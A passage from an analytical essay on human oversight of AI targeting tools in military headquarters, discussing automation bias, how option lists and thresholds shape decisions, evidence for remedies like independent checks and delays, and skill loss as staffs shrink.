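If Cohen's sources are right, the commanders had a warning and knowingly took the risk, so automation bias is not the best explanation for Minab. Kahn and colleagues distinguish an individual's bias from the failure of an organisation that tells people, through its procedures, to trust software more than they should. Better training for individual reviewers would not fix the organisational failure, because senior officers set the pace and decide which checks to skip.

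### When the options settle the decision

The selection of options shown to a commander can settle a decision before anyone reviews it. Suppose a drone finds an enemy radar next to a village clinic. A planning tool scores possible responses on speed and the chance of destroying the radar, then shows the commander the top three: a missile, an air strike and artillery. The commander compares them carefully and picks the missile as the most accurate. Jamming the radar, flying around it and waiting for nightfall all scored too low to appear. The people who wrote the scoring rule had in effect decided on an attack before the commander saw any options.

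Labels have a similar effect. If a file describes a compound as a naval base, the reviewer will probably ask which weapon to use against it. If it is labelled "naval base, with one building of unknown use", the obvious next step is to find out what that building is. Albergotti compares choosing targets in Maven to ordering from a food delivery app that recommends places you might like. People can search such an app for something else, but are less likely to when in a hurry.

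Thresholds also determine what reviewers see. Israel has used a system called Lavender to search databases of suspected combatants in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If a commander accepts everyone such a system rates at least 80% likely to be a fighter, up to one in five people on the list could be a civilian, even if the ratings are accurate. A reviewer who only checks that each name meets the threshold will approve them all.

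There is little direct evidence on whether the list of options shapes officers' decisions. The closest result so far comes from language models, which often chose "none of the above" when Jensen and colleagues added it to a question about arms control. An experiment could show two groups of officers the same situation, giving one group three ways to attack and the other two ways to attack and one way to wait. If the second group attacked much less often, the list would be shaping their decisions.

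A tool could always show the best option that does not use force, list the kinds of response it left out, and explain why it left them out. This takes a little screen space but gives the commander a chance to object to the scoring rule.

### Remedies and their evidence

The evidence is strongest for independent checking. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people think critically about a machine's output and verify it themselves. The Minab case also supports independent checking, because a short internet search could have given reviewers information that hours of studying the target file would not. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This should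 help if the AI searches current images and public sources, but not if it rereads the same database.

Asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the machine's advice is promising and takes little effort. Both survey experiments used this order, but neither had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they do not show how much the order helps.

Evidence is mixed on whether showing reviewers uncertainty and sources helps. In the West Point study, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was labelled as extensively tested, but the label made almost no difference to the young people from the general public. Information about reliability may therefore mainly help people who know how to use it. Romeo and Conti found that overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

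People can also ignore a warning they have seen, as the commanders reportedly did before Minab. Suppose 2 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and a warning about old data appears on both of them and on 400 correct ones. Only one warning in 201 marks a wrong target, so reviewers in a hurry will soon learn to dismiss them. Yet 20 reviewers could check all 402 targets, at ten minutes each, in less than three and a half hours. For fixed targets, software could block approval until someone has done the check and signed for it.

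A mandatory delay would require fewer reviewers than it might seem. At 1,000 targets a day, a minimum of five minutes per target requires four reviewers on duty around the clock, and 30 minutes requires 21. A building will usually still be there an hour later, although the people or weapons inside may have left. The delay would be unacceptable during a missile salvo. It is also useless by itself, since a reviewer can spend five minutes on an incorrect file without noticing the error. Reviewers should have a specific task to do in that time, such as finding one current source that confirms what the building is.

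Having a person or a second AI model argue against a strike is a plausible safeguard, but it is less well tested. A second model may expose a weak assumption, but it will repeat the first model's mistake if both rely on the same data, whereas a person can call another unit. Either may become a formality once everyone expects the objection and knows how to answer it. Planting known errors in exercises would show whether the dissenter catches them.

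The case for practising without the tool is mostly indirect. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. But in the West Point comparison, practice scores did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. In a closer military example, Patriot officers had lost some of their skill in following ordinary air traffic. Practice is worth the time in any case, because a headquarters has to keep working when jamming cuts it off from its software.

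### Smaller headquarters and the skill to judge

Richards and Arrington argue that AI should shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, while largely preserving the part that coordinates it and is accountable for it. They would begin with the running estimate, each staff section's continually updated assessment of its own area, because the Army found that commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need. A smaller staff can also disperse more easily and gives off fewer radio signals. This is a serious advantage because human review depends on the headquarters surviving missile attacks.

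Richards and Arrington also acknowledge the drawback that a small staff may not have the spare people who help a headquarters survive a broken network link or the loss of a section chief during a crisis.

Cutting staff also cuts the time available for review. If a headquarters loses four-fifths of its people while its software produces ten times as many options, each option gets one-fiftieth as much attention as before. The commander can limit the damage by capping the number of options and keeping some of the posts for reviewers. Cutting a staff of 2,000 to 60 instead of 20 would still remove 97% of the posts, and it would leave 40 more people to check targets.

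The loss of skill is harder to see. Officers learn to judge plans partly by writing poor ones and hearing from more experienced colleagues what is wrong with them. Much of that learning happens in the junior jobs that AI can most easily replace. Suppose one in ten junior planners eventually becomes an expert reviewer. A force that needs 30 new experts a year then has to train 300 junior planners annually. If it trains only 60, it will get six experts a year. The shortage will not appear until the present experts retire, so a smaller staff could still perform very well for a decade.

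AI could also help officers learn. A lieutenant might write 50 plans in a month and test each in a simulator, compared with only a few in a traditional course. This would build judgement only if the lieutenant wrote the plans personally and the simulator was reasonably accurate.

There is still little evidence on skill loss among military planners. The West Point results are encouraging about new officers, but they do not show how those officers will perform after ten years with a tool that is usually right. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with sergeants and with mid- and late-career officers.

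The smaller headquarters that Richards and Arrington want to test would be a good place to look for the problem. Several times a year, its staff could plan an operation with the software switched off and review machine-written plans with planted errors. If their scores fell from one year to the next, the Army would have a reason to restore some junior posts while it still had experienced officers to teach the people who filled them.
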